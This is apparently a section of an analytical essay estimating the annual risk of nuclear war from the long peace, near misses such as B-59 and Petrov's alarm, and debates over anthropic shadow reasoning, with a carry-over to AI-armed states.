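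In the largest survey of specialists, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert answered 5 percent, or about 0.25 percent a year, and the median superforecaster answered 1 percent, or about 0.05 percent a year. A sample of the American public gave 10 percent, or about 0.5 percent a year.

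These forecasts are well below Laplace's 1.3 percent, partly because they exclude smaller nuclear attacks. The participants who worried least tended to cite the long success of deterrence. Their low forecasts therefore rest partly on the long peace, and treating them as separate evidence that deterrence works would count the same 77 years twice.

Several of the estimates are close to 1 percent, but they are not all independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Rethink Priorities includes the figure from Barrett and colleagues in its average, and Hellman's upper limit comes from the same record without a failure as Laplace's estimate. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, also notes that people tend to guess either 1 or 50 percent, which suggests that intuition is too coarse to estimate the risk. When a US senator's office asked 79 experts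 in 2005 about the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere within ten years, their answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

### How much of the record carries over

All of these figures are about nuclear weapons. To apply them to states armed with advanced AI, one has to choose a carry-over weight, w, between 0 and 1, which sets how much each year of nuclear peace counts as evidence about those states. At w = 1, the 77 years count in full, as if AI-armed powers had already deterred each other for that long. At w = 0.1 they count as 7.7 years, and at w = 0 they count for nothing.

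The calculation also needs a prior for the AI case. The one used here is a Gamma distribution with shape 0.5 and 10 years, which works as if someone had already watched for ten years and seen half a failure. Its average hazard is 0.5/10, or 5 percent a year. Adding 77w years without a failure changes the average to

0.5/(10 + 77w),

and the chance of a failure within 20 years is

1 − [(10 + 77w)/(30 + 77w)]<sup>0.5</sup>.

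This prior is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the hazard it describes. The last two columns of the table therefore show the results under two other priors. One comes from Lundgren, who estimated the rate of general war in a world without nuclear weapons at 2.5 percent a year, based on two such wars in 80 years. The other has an average of 1 percent a year, equivalent to having seen half a failure in 50 years.

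| w | Nuclear years counted | Average annual hazard | 20-year risk | 20-year risk, Lundgren's prior | 20-year risk, 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 0.57% | 10% | 21% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 38.5 | 1.0% | 16% | 27% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 2.8% | 31% | 34% | 14% |
| 0 | 0 | 5.0% | 42% | 36% | 15% |

(Compounding 5 percent for 20 years would give 64 percent. The figure in the bottom row is 42 because the prior includes many hazards far below 5 percent, and the calculation averages over all of them.)

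With the 5 percent prior, the choice of w can quadruple the 20-year risk. Even counting the nuclear record in full, as if nothing important had changed, leaves a 10 percent chance of failure in 20 years. With Lundgren's prior, w matters much less, because the 80 years of earlier history outweigh the 77 years since 1949. It also matters less to someone who starts at 1 percent. If they already expect a low hazard for other reasons, such as Fearon's argument about how hard a disarming strike would be, their estimate depends little on the long peace.

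The weight w is how much evidence about AI each nuclear year provides, not the probability that the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI holds. Setting w to 0.5 is right for someone who is sure that each nuclear year is worth half a year of evidence about AI, and with the 5 percent prior it gives a 20-year risk of 16 percent. Someone who thinks the nuclear record is equally likely to apply in full or to be irrelevant should instead average the risks at w = 1 and w = 0, which gives a considerably higher risk of 26 percent.

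## What the near misses add

Near misses may tell us more than a count of years without a nuclear war, which gives October 1962 the same weight as any quiet month of the Cold War. A near miss is an accident, false alarm or crisis that could have led to nuclear use but did not, and there have been many. In each, something went wrong that might have started a war, and something else prevented it. How much a near miss should worry us depends mostly on the reliability of whatever prevented war.

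### The submarine B-59, October 1962

Four Soviet diesel submarines with nuclear torpedoes sailed for Cuba on 1 October 1962, as part of the deployment that set off the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the crisis, American ships and aircraft cornered one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives meant to signal a submarine to surface. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) reports that Washington had told Moscow about these signals but that nobody had told the submarine commanders.

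B-59 came up that night because its batteries were flat. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was aboard, and the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that gets government records declassified, has translated his only public account. He described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, searchlights, destroyers cutting across the submarine's path and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, was half blinded when he climbed out. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, later said that Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the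 officer in charge of the torpedo.

American deck logs record the pursuit, the practice charges and the surfacing. The account of Savitsky calling for the torpedo comes from the memories of men who did not witness the exchange on the tower, and their stories differ. In the best-known version, from the head of the radio intercept unit, Savitsky gives the order while depth charges are exploding around the submerged boat. In Ketov's version, he gives it after surfacing. Arkhipov resented the publicity and avoided the question of nuclear use, though he said that a commander who dived at once would have gone on believing he was under attack. This evidence is too weak to support the line "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", which the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quoted from the Archive's director in 2002. The line would also be true only if one torpedo fired at a destroyer would have led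 to a general nuclear war, which is likely enough to be frightening but far from certain.

### The NORAD alarm, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live display. This corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

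The best evidence that the safeguards worked is Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter, which the White House aide William Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, according to Brown, officers at two other command centres had noticed that something was wrong. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars detected none of them, and the launch-detection satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. An emergency conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes, and the higher-level conference that would have included the president never met. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him on board, but no nuclear forces went on alert.

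Brown had an interest in reassuring Carter, and the timing he gave is hard to reconcile with records later published by the National Security Archive. They show that eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way.

The most famous story is also the least reliable. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told a colleague that Odom woke him at three in the morning to report 250 incoming missiles, called back to say there were 2,200, and then called off the alarm a minute before Brzezinski was going to phone the president. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dated this call to November 1979, while Lewis and colleagues place it in June 1980, when a faulty 46-cent chip caused another alarm. The Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a different episode, in which the Pentagon told Odom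 about a single missile launched off Oregon. Brzezinski may have merged two alarms into one story.

### Petrov's alarm, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was covering someone else's shift. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and the system could not pick out their exhaust trails, so he told his superiors that the alarm was false. He waited another 15 to 20 minutes to learn that he was right. The satellite had probably mistaken reflected sunlight for missile launches.

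Historians have little reason to doubt Petrov's account of that night, but they disagree about what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack. Pavel Podvig (2022), who runs the research project Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, argues that Soviet planners expected to absorb an attack before retaliating, and that the popular story is wrong to assume they were ready to launch on warning alone. The computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command, where at least three more command centres would have assessed it, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the error. Even if none had, he thinks the most the General Staff could have done was issue a preliminary command that readied the forces, and no missile would have been launched before nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil.

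Podvig concedes that nobody knows what a confirmed alarm would have led to, and that Petrov could not have known either. Lewis and colleagues, by contrast, write that Moscow had eight to ten minutes that night in which it could have retaliated. Podvig explains in much more detail how the Soviet forces worked, and his account suggests the incident was much less dangerous than its reputation implies. But it assumes that the leadership would have followed its own doctrine in a very tense month, weeks after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner.

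### Able Archer, November 1983

Six weeks later NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in a command exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet intelligence had been watching for signs of a surprise attack since at least 1981, and worried that an attack might be disguised as an exercise. Able Archer accidentally produced several of these signs. Documents collected by the National Security Archive mention new procedures for releasing weapons, consultations with officials in Washington and London, and slips of the tongue in which staff referred to B-52 flights as nuclear "strikes".

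The Soviet air force raised its alert level in Eastern Europe. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) reported from newly released records that it also loaded nuclear bombs onto aircraft there. American commanders would ordinarily have raised their own alert level in response, but Leonard Perroots, the senior US air force intelligence officer in Europe, advised against it without knowing how alarmed the Soviets were.

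The Soviet alert is well documented, but what Soviet leaders believed is not, and Moscow has released no papers on how its top leaders reacted. A presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). Andrian Danilevich, a general on the Soviet General Staff at the time, said that there had been no war scare at its headquarters and that nobody there expected an imminent strike. The historian Sean Maloney (2016) points out that scholars disagree about what kind of event it was. Some rank it with the Cuban crisis, while others see it as one more episode in the propaganda contest over new missiles in Europe.

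Loading bombs as a precaution is far from deciding to use them. The greater danger was probably that each side would keep responding to the other's precautions, and Perroots prevented that cycle from starting.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights, and Russian radar crews mistook it for a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch five weeks earlier, giving coordinates and a range of dates, but the message apparently never reached them. Lewis and colleagues write that President Yeltsin received one of the three briefcases used to authorise a nuclear launch, and discussed the rocket by phone with a senior general for several minutes until it was clear the rocket would land outside Russia.

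Accounts of how close Yeltsin came to a decision are mostly second-hand. A US senator later described Russia's command system as operating "in a combat mode" amid wild confusion, while Lewis and colleagues think that the technology worked and only the rocket's identity was in doubt. Tracking the rocket was enough to resolve that doubt, and Yeltsin had little reason in 1995 to expect an American attack. Researchers at Chatham House, a British institute, later compared this case with the two from 1983, partly to see how the political climate affects such decisions. A rocket on the same path in the autumn of 1983 would have been much more worrying.

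### Luck or safeguards

The political scientist Scott Sagan, who wrote *The Limits of Safety* (1993), considers false alarms like those at NORAD "normal accidents", the kind that a complex system will produce sooner or later even when everyone is careful. What happened after the 1979 alarm strongly supports his case. Brown told Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had eliminated any chance of a repeat. Within seven months, NORAD's computers had produced three more false alerts. In June 1980, they sent messages in which some of the zeros in the count of incoming missiles had turned into twos, and bomber crews started their engines. The rules had fixed the known fault, but the new alarms had a different cause. According to the National Security Archive, Sagan also argued that the same errors might have had much worse results during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

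The Cuban crisis shows what he had in mind. On the day of the B-59 incident, an American U-2 spy plane on a flight to the North Pole strayed over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters chased it, and two American fighters took off to escort it home. Because of the crisis alert, ground crews had replaced their ordinary missiles with nuclear ones. By Sagan's account, only the discipline of each pilot, alone in his cockpit, prevented their use. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had chosen to take that risk.

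Lewis and colleagues list 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 and conclude that individuals often prevented disaster by ignoring protocol. In one, a British intelligence officer in Moscow received the agreed telephone signal that a Soviet attack was imminent. He guessed correctly that the Soviets had caught the agent who was supposed to send it, and did not tell London. Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote that report, goes further in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), which disputes the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into restraint. If luck ended some of these crises, officials who remember them as well managed will be overconfident in the next one.

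Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, argues the opposite. He reviews 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concludes that the people in charge were, with rare exceptions, careful and responsible, and that none of the incidents came very close to nuclear use. Two of the five cases fit this view well. In 1979, independent sensors contradicted the false display almost immediately, as their designers intended, and in 1995 the Russians tracked the rocket and waited. If Podvig is right about Soviet procedures, 1983 fits too, since the system did not depend on one man's judgment. NORAD also seems to have learned from experience, since it launched fighters during the 1979 alarm but kept them on the ground in June 1980.

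Some of this dispute is about how to classify human judgment. Brown praised a design that let people override the computers, so for him a sceptical officer is one of the safeguards. Lewis and colleagues tend to treat the same officer as the person who rescued a failing system. The right classification depends on how many other officers would have done the same. Petrov's decision was a safeguard if 99 out of 100 officers in his post would have distrusted the alarm, but largely luck if only 60 would have. Nobody knows the figure for Soviet officers in 1983, and even if we did, we could not infer from it how an AI system in the same post would behave.

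B-59 is the hardest case for Tertrais's argument. On the other three submarines, according to Lewis and colleagues, the captain and the political officer could together authorise firing the nuclear torpedo, but B-59 also needed a third officer's consent. The man who calmed Savitsky was there only because a brigade's chief of staff has to sail on one of its boats, and a blocked stairway gave him time to speak. The safeguards in the warning systems look fairly strong, at least in peacetime, whereas the Cuban crisis involved several simultaneous failures that the leaders did not know about. Hellman (2022) adds that the leaders also made mistakes. In the month before the crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev had each set red lines that later limited their options, and during the crisis Kennedy forgot that the United States had already put comparable missiles in Turkey.

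### Turning near misses into an annual risk

Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen reported in 1965 that Kennedy had put the odds of war over Cuba between 1 in 3 and even. If those odds were right, the crisis alone carried as much risk as a constant annual hazard of 0.5 to 0.9 percent over the 77 years since 1949. (The lower figure solves (1 − h)<sup>77</sup> = 2/3, and the upper one solves (1 − h)<sup>77</sup> = 1/2.) Bundy's upper limit of 1 in 100 gives an annual hazard of about 0.013 percent, at least forty times lower.

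Kennedy was in an unusually good position to judge, but he never learned about B-59. Graves notes that Kennedy also died without learning that Soviet nuclear weapons were already in Cuba when his government was within 48 hours of a planned invasion. Fidel Castro told Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, in 1992 that those weapons would have been used against an invasion. These facts suggest a higher figure than Kennedy's. But his figure was for war, which might have stayed conventional, and both leaders were looking hard for a way out. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, allows that Kennedy may have been too pessimistic, but finds it sobering that a president would start a confrontation while believing such odds. Scouras thinks today's evidence could support either Kennedy's figure or Bundy's.

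Graves built a forecast from two incidents, the Cuban crisis and Petrov's alarm. He counted one gap of 21 years between them and 36 more years without a third, which gives an average of one such incident every 57 years. He assumed that each had roughly a 30 to 60 percent chance of causing a nuclear war. Multiplying the averages gives about 0.8 percent a year, or 27 percent over 40 years, although Graves reports only 11 percent for that period. The forecast is weak because it assumes Petrov's alarm was as dangerous as the Cuban crisis. If Podvig is even roughly right, the alarm's chance of causing a war was a small fraction of 30 percent.

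In December 2021, Julia Galef, the host of the podcast *Rationally Speaking*, told Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, that she would have given many of the near misses about a 25 percent chance of ending in nuclear war. Taken together, those odds made it very surprising that no nuclear war had happened, so she doubted her ability to judge the individual cases. Ord agreed that an approach that produces such a high total risk has probably gone wrong somewhere. He added that it is extremely hard to assign probabilities to past events whose outcome we know, and that very little has been written about how to do it.

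Suppose, purely for illustration, that there were ten serious incidents in 77 years and that each carried the same independent risk.

| Risk of war per incident (illustration) | Chance of getting through all ten | Average annual risk over 77 years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 35% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 82% | 0.26% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 0.065% |

Getting through ten incidents without nuclear war is about 15 times more likely if each carried a 2 percent risk than if each carried a 25 percent risk. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally plausible should now be about 94 percent confident in the lower one. (This treats survival as ordinary evidence, which some philosophers dispute because a nuclear war might have left nobody to record it.) Like quiet years, though, near misses hardly help distinguish a 2 percent risk from a 0.5 percent risk, since the chances of getting through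 all ten are 82 and 95 percent.

Survival is also quite compatible with one extremely dangerous crisis. If the Cuban crisis carried a 1 in 3 risk and nine other incidents carried 1 percent each, the chance of getting through all ten would be 61 percent. The average annual risk would be about 0.55 percent, and nearly four-fifths of it would come from Cuba. This pattern is more realistic than ten equal risks. Galef's problem arises only when people apply odds like Kennedy's to one incident after another, so it is no reason to dismiss his estimate.

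Galef's 25 percent could also be a reasonable first guess if the incidents were not independent. Suppose there were a 1 in 4 chance that nuclear command systems are so fragile that any serious false alarm starts a war, and a 3 in 4 chance that they are robust enough that none does. The first alarm would then carry a 25 percent risk, but the chance of surviving ten would be 75 percent instead of 5.6 percent. After surviving the first, we would know that the systems were robust, and the right estimate for every later alarm would be close to zero. Real systems fall between these extremes, and people replace them. Still, anyone who starts with a high estimate should lower it as more alarms pass without war, whether or not the incidents are independent.

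### Which incidents get counted

The number ten in the table is arbitrary. Graves uses two incidents, Lewis and colleagues 13, and Tertrais 49. At a 25 percent risk each, the chance of surviving all 49 would be less than one in a million, so it makes no sense to combine the longest list with the highest risk per incident. Three of the 13 incidents Lewis and colleagues list belong to the Cuban crisis. Kennedy's estimate was meant to cover that whole crisis, so adding a separate risk for B-59 would count some of the danger twice.

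Researchers and journalists pick incidents because they are alarming, and the stories tend to become more dramatic with retelling, as happened with Brzezinski's phone call and Petrov's alarm. Most alarms that officers dismissed in seconds never became stories. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet specialist in nuclear command, said that false alarms were frequent, and a US State Department adviser wrote in 1979 that they were "not a rare occurrence". Averaging the famous cases will therefore overstate how dangerous a typical false alarm is.

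Secrecy hides incidents of every kind, including some that may have been worse than the known ones. The submarine commanders kept quiet about B-59 for more than thirty years, and the public did not learn of one of the American false alerts of 1980 until 2012. Podvig mentions that the Soviet Union apparently had a training-tape accident of its own in the 1970s, but little else is known about it. Lewis and colleagues found hardly any public information about incidents in China or North Korea, and warned that this does not mean there were none. Governments also have reasons to play down incidents that become public. In 1984, the State Department asked for a sanitised version of an intelligence estimate on the Soviet war scare before sharing it with NATO allies.

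A newly discovered near miss is less alarming than it seems, because it is also another case that did not lead to nuclear war. If twenty comparable false alarms had happened for every one we knew about, triggers would be twenty times more common than we thought. But since none of them led to war, the highest plausible risk per alarm would fall by about the same factor, and the upper limit on the annual risk would stay close to 4 percent. The discovery should raise the estimated risk only if its details show that safeguards were weaker than we had assumed, as the details of the B-59 incident did.

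## Whether survival biases the record

The estimates so far treat 77 years without a nuclear war as ordinary evidence, like a long run of coin tosses without a head. One objection to all of them is that if a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study the record. Anyone who looks back will therefore find a past without such a war, however dangerous that past was. The 77 years might then be little or no evidence that the risk was low.

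This claimed bias got its name from *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), a paper about asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. People estimate the risk of such events from how often they have happened. Ćirković and colleagues argue that this method systematically underestimates the risk of events that leave no observers. They think estimates based on history deserve no confidence when the event is certain to kill everyone.

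### How the shadow is supposed to work

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković 2007) gives the simplest version. In some past period, a catastrophe happens with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. His example is an eruption at least as large as Toba's in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, with P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1.

If 50 of 100 Earth-like planets have an eruption, and people survive on only five of those 50 but on all the others, 55 planets still have people. Only five of these 55, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past, but the true chance of an eruption was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. In general, if P is the chance of a catastrophe and Q is the chance that people survive it, the share of surviving planets with a catastrophe in their past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ), which is never more than P. The gap widens as the catastrophe gets deadlier.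 If Q is zero, survivors never find a catastrophe in their past, whatever P is.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that people on a surviving planet should multiply their estimate by 5.5. Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that they should not correct the estimate at all.

### Thomas's reply

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and that it doesn't matter in itself whether we could have had different evidence. The paper opens with two analogies that make the anthropic shadow look convincing. In one, Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. Her catch is no evidence about how many small fish live in the pond, because she could not have caught them. A past without fatal eruptions seems equally poor evidence about fatal eruptions. But if Sarah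 knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that there are no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one.

In the other analogy, David looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, since he could have found ten such people even if the diet were bad. If he had instead chosen ten young people at random and all had reached 100, that would be very good evidence. Thomas thinks neither version is exactly like our situation, so he turns to a model.

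In Thomas's Supervolcano model, an eruption happens before each generation with an unknown chance P, and life survives each eruption with a known chance Q. Jack belongs to a late generation and learns from the geological record that eruptions came before a fraction f of the generations so far. Thomas claims that Jack should become confident that P is close to f, just as if he were estimating the bias of a coin.

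To show this, Thomas starts from the coin and changes one thing at a time. He first gives the person tossing it a dog that sometimes barks at heads but happens to stay silent throughout. Once the tosser has counted the heads, the dog's silence gives no further evidence about the coin, because the probability of silence depends only on the number of heads. Thomas then replaces heads with eruptions and barking with extinction, and has Jill watch from Mars, where there are no eruptions. Jill would exist whatever happened on Earth, and Thomas argues that she too should trust the observed frequency. Jack can know everything about Earth's history that Jill knows. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and neither fact is more likely at one value of P than at another, so Jack should agree with her.

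The 5.5 in Ćirković's example comes from assuming that Jack already knows P is 1/2. He should then expect eruptions before only about 1 in 11 past generations, since he knows that none was fatal. But if he doesn't know P and finds eruptions before 1 in 11 generations, he should not conclude that P is 1/2, because that would ignore how unlikely his survival would have been if it were.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects cancel. Suppose Q is 0.1, and Jack finds one eruption in eleven generations and is deciding whether P is 1/11 or 1/2.

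| Jack's evidence (illustration) | Probability if P = 1/11 | Probability if P = 1/2 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived eleven generations | 39% | 0.14% | The lower P, by 281 to 1 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given that life survived | 9.9% | 39% | The higher P, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both | 3.9% | 0.054% | The lower P, by 72 to 1 |

He would get the same odds of 72 to 1 from a plain coin that landed heads once in eleven tosses. The shadow argument includes the 3.9 to 1 in favour of the higher risk but omits the 281 to 1 against it. Thomas calls this a form of base-rate neglect, the mistake of interpreting a medical test result without considering how common the disease is.

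Thomas finds the same omission in a 2019 estimate of natural extinction risk by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. Humanity has survived for 200,000 years, which favours an annual risk of 1 in 100 million over one of 7 in 100,000 by about a million to one. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors worried that this evidence would disappear if a species needs 200,000 years to start studying its own past, since any species that did so would find a history at least that long. Thomas replies that a species facing the higher risk would hardly ever last long enough to start, so the fact that one did is equally strong evidence for the lower risk.

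The mistake seems to be common. In *Anthropics made easy?*, Stuart Armstrong says he asked seven people at or around an effective altruism conference whether surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous, and five got it wrong. Armstrong thinks they are misled by the true statement that anyone discussing the question must have survived, whether the Cold War was safe or dangerous. That statement is about the probability of survival given that people are discussing the question, while the question was about the probability that the Cold War was safe given survival.

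### Who you might have been

Some people dispute that Jack and Jill should reason alike from an ordinary chance, because the number of people who ever live depends on whether Earth's eruptions are fatal. Whether they should depends on how to reason about your own place among all the people who might have existed, a problem philosophers call self-location.

Jessica Taylor (2023), in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, explains the two leading rules with an example. Suppose there will be either a billion or a trillion humans in total, with equal probability, and you know you are one of the first billion. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if someone had first picked a world according to its probability and then picked you at random from the people in it. Your exact place in the order of births is then 1,000 times more likely in the smaller world, so by this reasoning,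 known as the doomsday argument, you should be nearly certain that humanity will end early.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you are more likely to be in a world with more people. The larger world therefore starts with an advantage of 1,000 to 1, which exactly cancels the doomsday argument. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) argues for the underlying principle that a long-lived human race would have given you a much greater chance of existing.

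Taylor had expected the shadow to hold under SSA if the universe had only one inhabited world, and tested this with a Cold War example. The Cold War has a 99 percent chance of causing extinction in a dangerous version and a 10 percent chance in a safer one. A billion people live before it and, if there is no extinction, another billion live after it. Someone who finds themselves living afterwards should favour the safer version by 90 to 1 under both SSA and SIA, because the chances of survival are 90 percent and 1 percent. The two rules can differ only when the worlds that remain possible have different populations, and here every surviving world has two billion people.

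Thomas uses neither rule. He relies on the principle that if you know the chance of an event, your confidence in it should match that chance. But if you apply the principle before you know who you are, learning who you are can move your confidence away from the chance. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the world contains 10 people or 100, and you start at even odds. Learning that you are Jacob, who is one of the 10 or one of the 100, then shifts the odds to about 10 to 1 for the smaller world, which no longer matches the coin. Thomas would apply the principle in ordinary life, where people know who they are, and accept whatever follows for the case where they don't. He expects this step to be controversial, and his argument depends on it. His earlier paper, *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas, 2021), develops the principle in detail and also uses it to answer the doomsday argument.

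Nobody has settled which rule is right. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposes dropping SSA and updating on everything you know, including your memories, without asking which observer you are. In a small universe, this makes survival good evidence of safety. In an infinite one, somebody with exactly your memories exists at almost any level of risk, so survival would show nothing, but most other observations would also stop being evidence for the same reason. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) addresses a related question and concludes that our existence reveals hardly anything about how common life is. *How to Select Observers* (2020) argues that these effects can change completely with the assumptions. They tend to arise when someone picks a world and then a person from it, but not when a person is simply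 there to ask the question.

### What would bring the shadow back

In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Toby Crisford (2022) found that the anthropic shadow argument needs two assumptions. The first is that there are so many inhabited planets that some reach the present stage of history even if the risk is high. The second is that you should reason as if you could only have been someone living at that stage. Reaching it would then be no surprise at any level of risk, so survival would not count as evidence of safety.

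It is easy to believe that there are many planets, but much harder to justify restricting the reference class, the group of people you might have been, to those at the same stage. Crisford asks what the same stage would mean for aliens, offering 4.5 billion years into a planet's history or 100,000 years after the first language as possibilities. With a wider class, the calculation gives the ordinary estimate plus an adjustment from the doomsday argument. Bostrom wrote in his book *Anthropic Bias* that respectable conclusions of this kind should not depend much on the choice of class, and he rejected the doomsday argument because it does. The anthropic shadow also depends heavily on that choice.

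In the comments on *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose, 2024), a forum post that introduced Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden showed that SSA leaves a small gap even without a restricted class if there are several planets. If there are two planets and the risk in each period is equally likely to be 50 percent or 10 percent, someone who has survived one period should assign the higher risk a probability of 38.5 percent under SSA and 35.7 percent under SIA, both well below the original 50 percent. Another commenter, Trammell, traced the remaining gap to the doomsday argument. Trammell thought survival would provide no evidence about the risk only if you reasoned as if someone had first picked a date and then a world with people alive on that date, a rule that probably nobody holds.

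Two people who defended the shadow in these discussions later changed their minds. Jonas Moss argued, in reply to Crisford, that we have to take our existence as given because we could never observe the alternative. Crisford answered with a game of Russian roulette, and Moss withdrew the argument. In the game, one gun fires 999 times in 1,000, the other fires once in 1,000, and you have just survived a shot from one of them, chosen at random. If surviving told you nothing about which gun it was, you should be indifferent between keeping it and switching for the next shot. But players who always keep the gun survive both shots about half the time, while players who always switch survive both about once in 1,000 games.

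Will Howard tried a similar defence in 2024, under Rose's post. In his game, a player who has survived many draws from a jar in which a red ball means extinction must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10 percent risk. Howard expected survivors to be too confident that red balls were rare, and so to draw again too often. But when he simulated the game, treating survival as ordinary evidence gave the best strategy.

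### A war with survivors

The anthropic shadow can hide an event completely only if the event leaves no survivors. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013), a short essay on mutual assured destruction, points out that a nuclear war between the superpowers would have killed billions of people but left many alive. The size of any bias therefore depends on how today's population compares with the population after such a war. The closer the two are, the stronger the evidence from the long peace that deterrence worked.

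If the annual risk of war were 0.1 percent, the chance of 80 years without one would be 0.999<sup>80</sup>, or 92 percent. At an annual risk of 2 percent, it would be 0.98<sup>80</sup>, or 20 percent. Treated as ordinary evidence, 80 years of survival therefore favour the lower risk by 4.6 to 1.

Now suppose that there are many worlds like ours with the same hazard, and that you could have been anyone alive in any of them today. If S is the share of worlds without a war and r is the share of people alive today, relative to a world without one, where a war has happened, the chance of finding yourself in a world without a war is

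S/[S + r(1 − S)].

If a war leaves half as many people, this figure is 96 percent at the lower hazard and 33 percent at the higher one, and the ratio between the two falls to 2.9. The table gives the two hazards equal prior probability.

| Population lost to a war (illustration) | No war found, 0.1% hazard | No war found, 2% hazard | Ratio | Confidence in the lower hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting by numbers | 92% | 20% | 4.6 | 82% |
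| 50% | 96% | 33% | 2.9 | 74% |
| 90% | 99% | 71% | 1.4 | 58% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

The weighting requires SSA, many inhabited worlds and a reference class of people living at the same stage of history. Under SIA the ratio stays at 4.6, because a hazard gets extra weight in exact proportion to the number of people it leaves alive. The ratio also stays at 4.6 under SSA if there is only one world, and for anyone who accepts Thomas's principle. Crisford rejects the narrow reference class as arbitrary. Finnveden finds SSA unreasonable in general, and especially so with small reference classes.

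The table also assumes that every world has the same hazard, which seems particularly doubtful for nuclear war. Finnveden noted that the difference between SSA and SIA disappears if a universe contains both dangerous and safe planets. If half the worlds had a hazard of 0.1 percent and half had 2 percent, then among people in worlds without a war, 4.6 times as many would live in the safer kind as in the more dangerous kind, which restores the original ratio. The danger of nuclear war depends on leaders, weapons and procedures, and there is little reason to think these would be equally dangerous everywhere.

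Even if we grant the weighting, a high annual risk of nuclear war does not fit the record well if such a war would leave many survivors. If the risk were 2 percent a year and a war killed half the population, two-thirds of all people alive today would be living after a nuclear war. Taylor credits a similar point to Michael Vassar, who observed that if the shadow argument were right, we should expect to find evidence of past nuclear mass deaths. Selection also cannot explain why there has been no nuclear strike on even one city since 1945, because almost everyone in the world would have survived to remember it.

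### How much to correct the estimates

The best-supported view is that the earlier estimates need no correction. The upper limit of 3.8 percent a year, the averages from Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior, and the inference from near misses all treat survival as ordinary evidence already. The near-miss inference differs from Jack's problem because we know roughly how many serious incidents there were and want to know how dangerous each one was, whereas Jack knows how deadly eruptions are and wants to know how often they happen. But the comparison with Jill still applies, since she could also watch our crises from Mars, and ten crises without a war would persuade her that each was less dangerous than she had feared.

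Someone who insists on the weighting can still calculate the correction. If a war would halve the population, the upper limit rises from 3.8 to 4.6 percent a year, and if it would leave only a tenth of people alive, the limit rises to 6.6 percent. In the earlier illustration of ten incidents, assuming that a war would halve the population lowers confidence from 94 to 89 percent that each incident carried a 2 percent risk of war rather than 25 percent. The upper limit disappears only for a war that leaves no survivors, and the earlier count of failures included nuclear attacks of every size.

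## How mutual vulnerability is supposed to keep the peace

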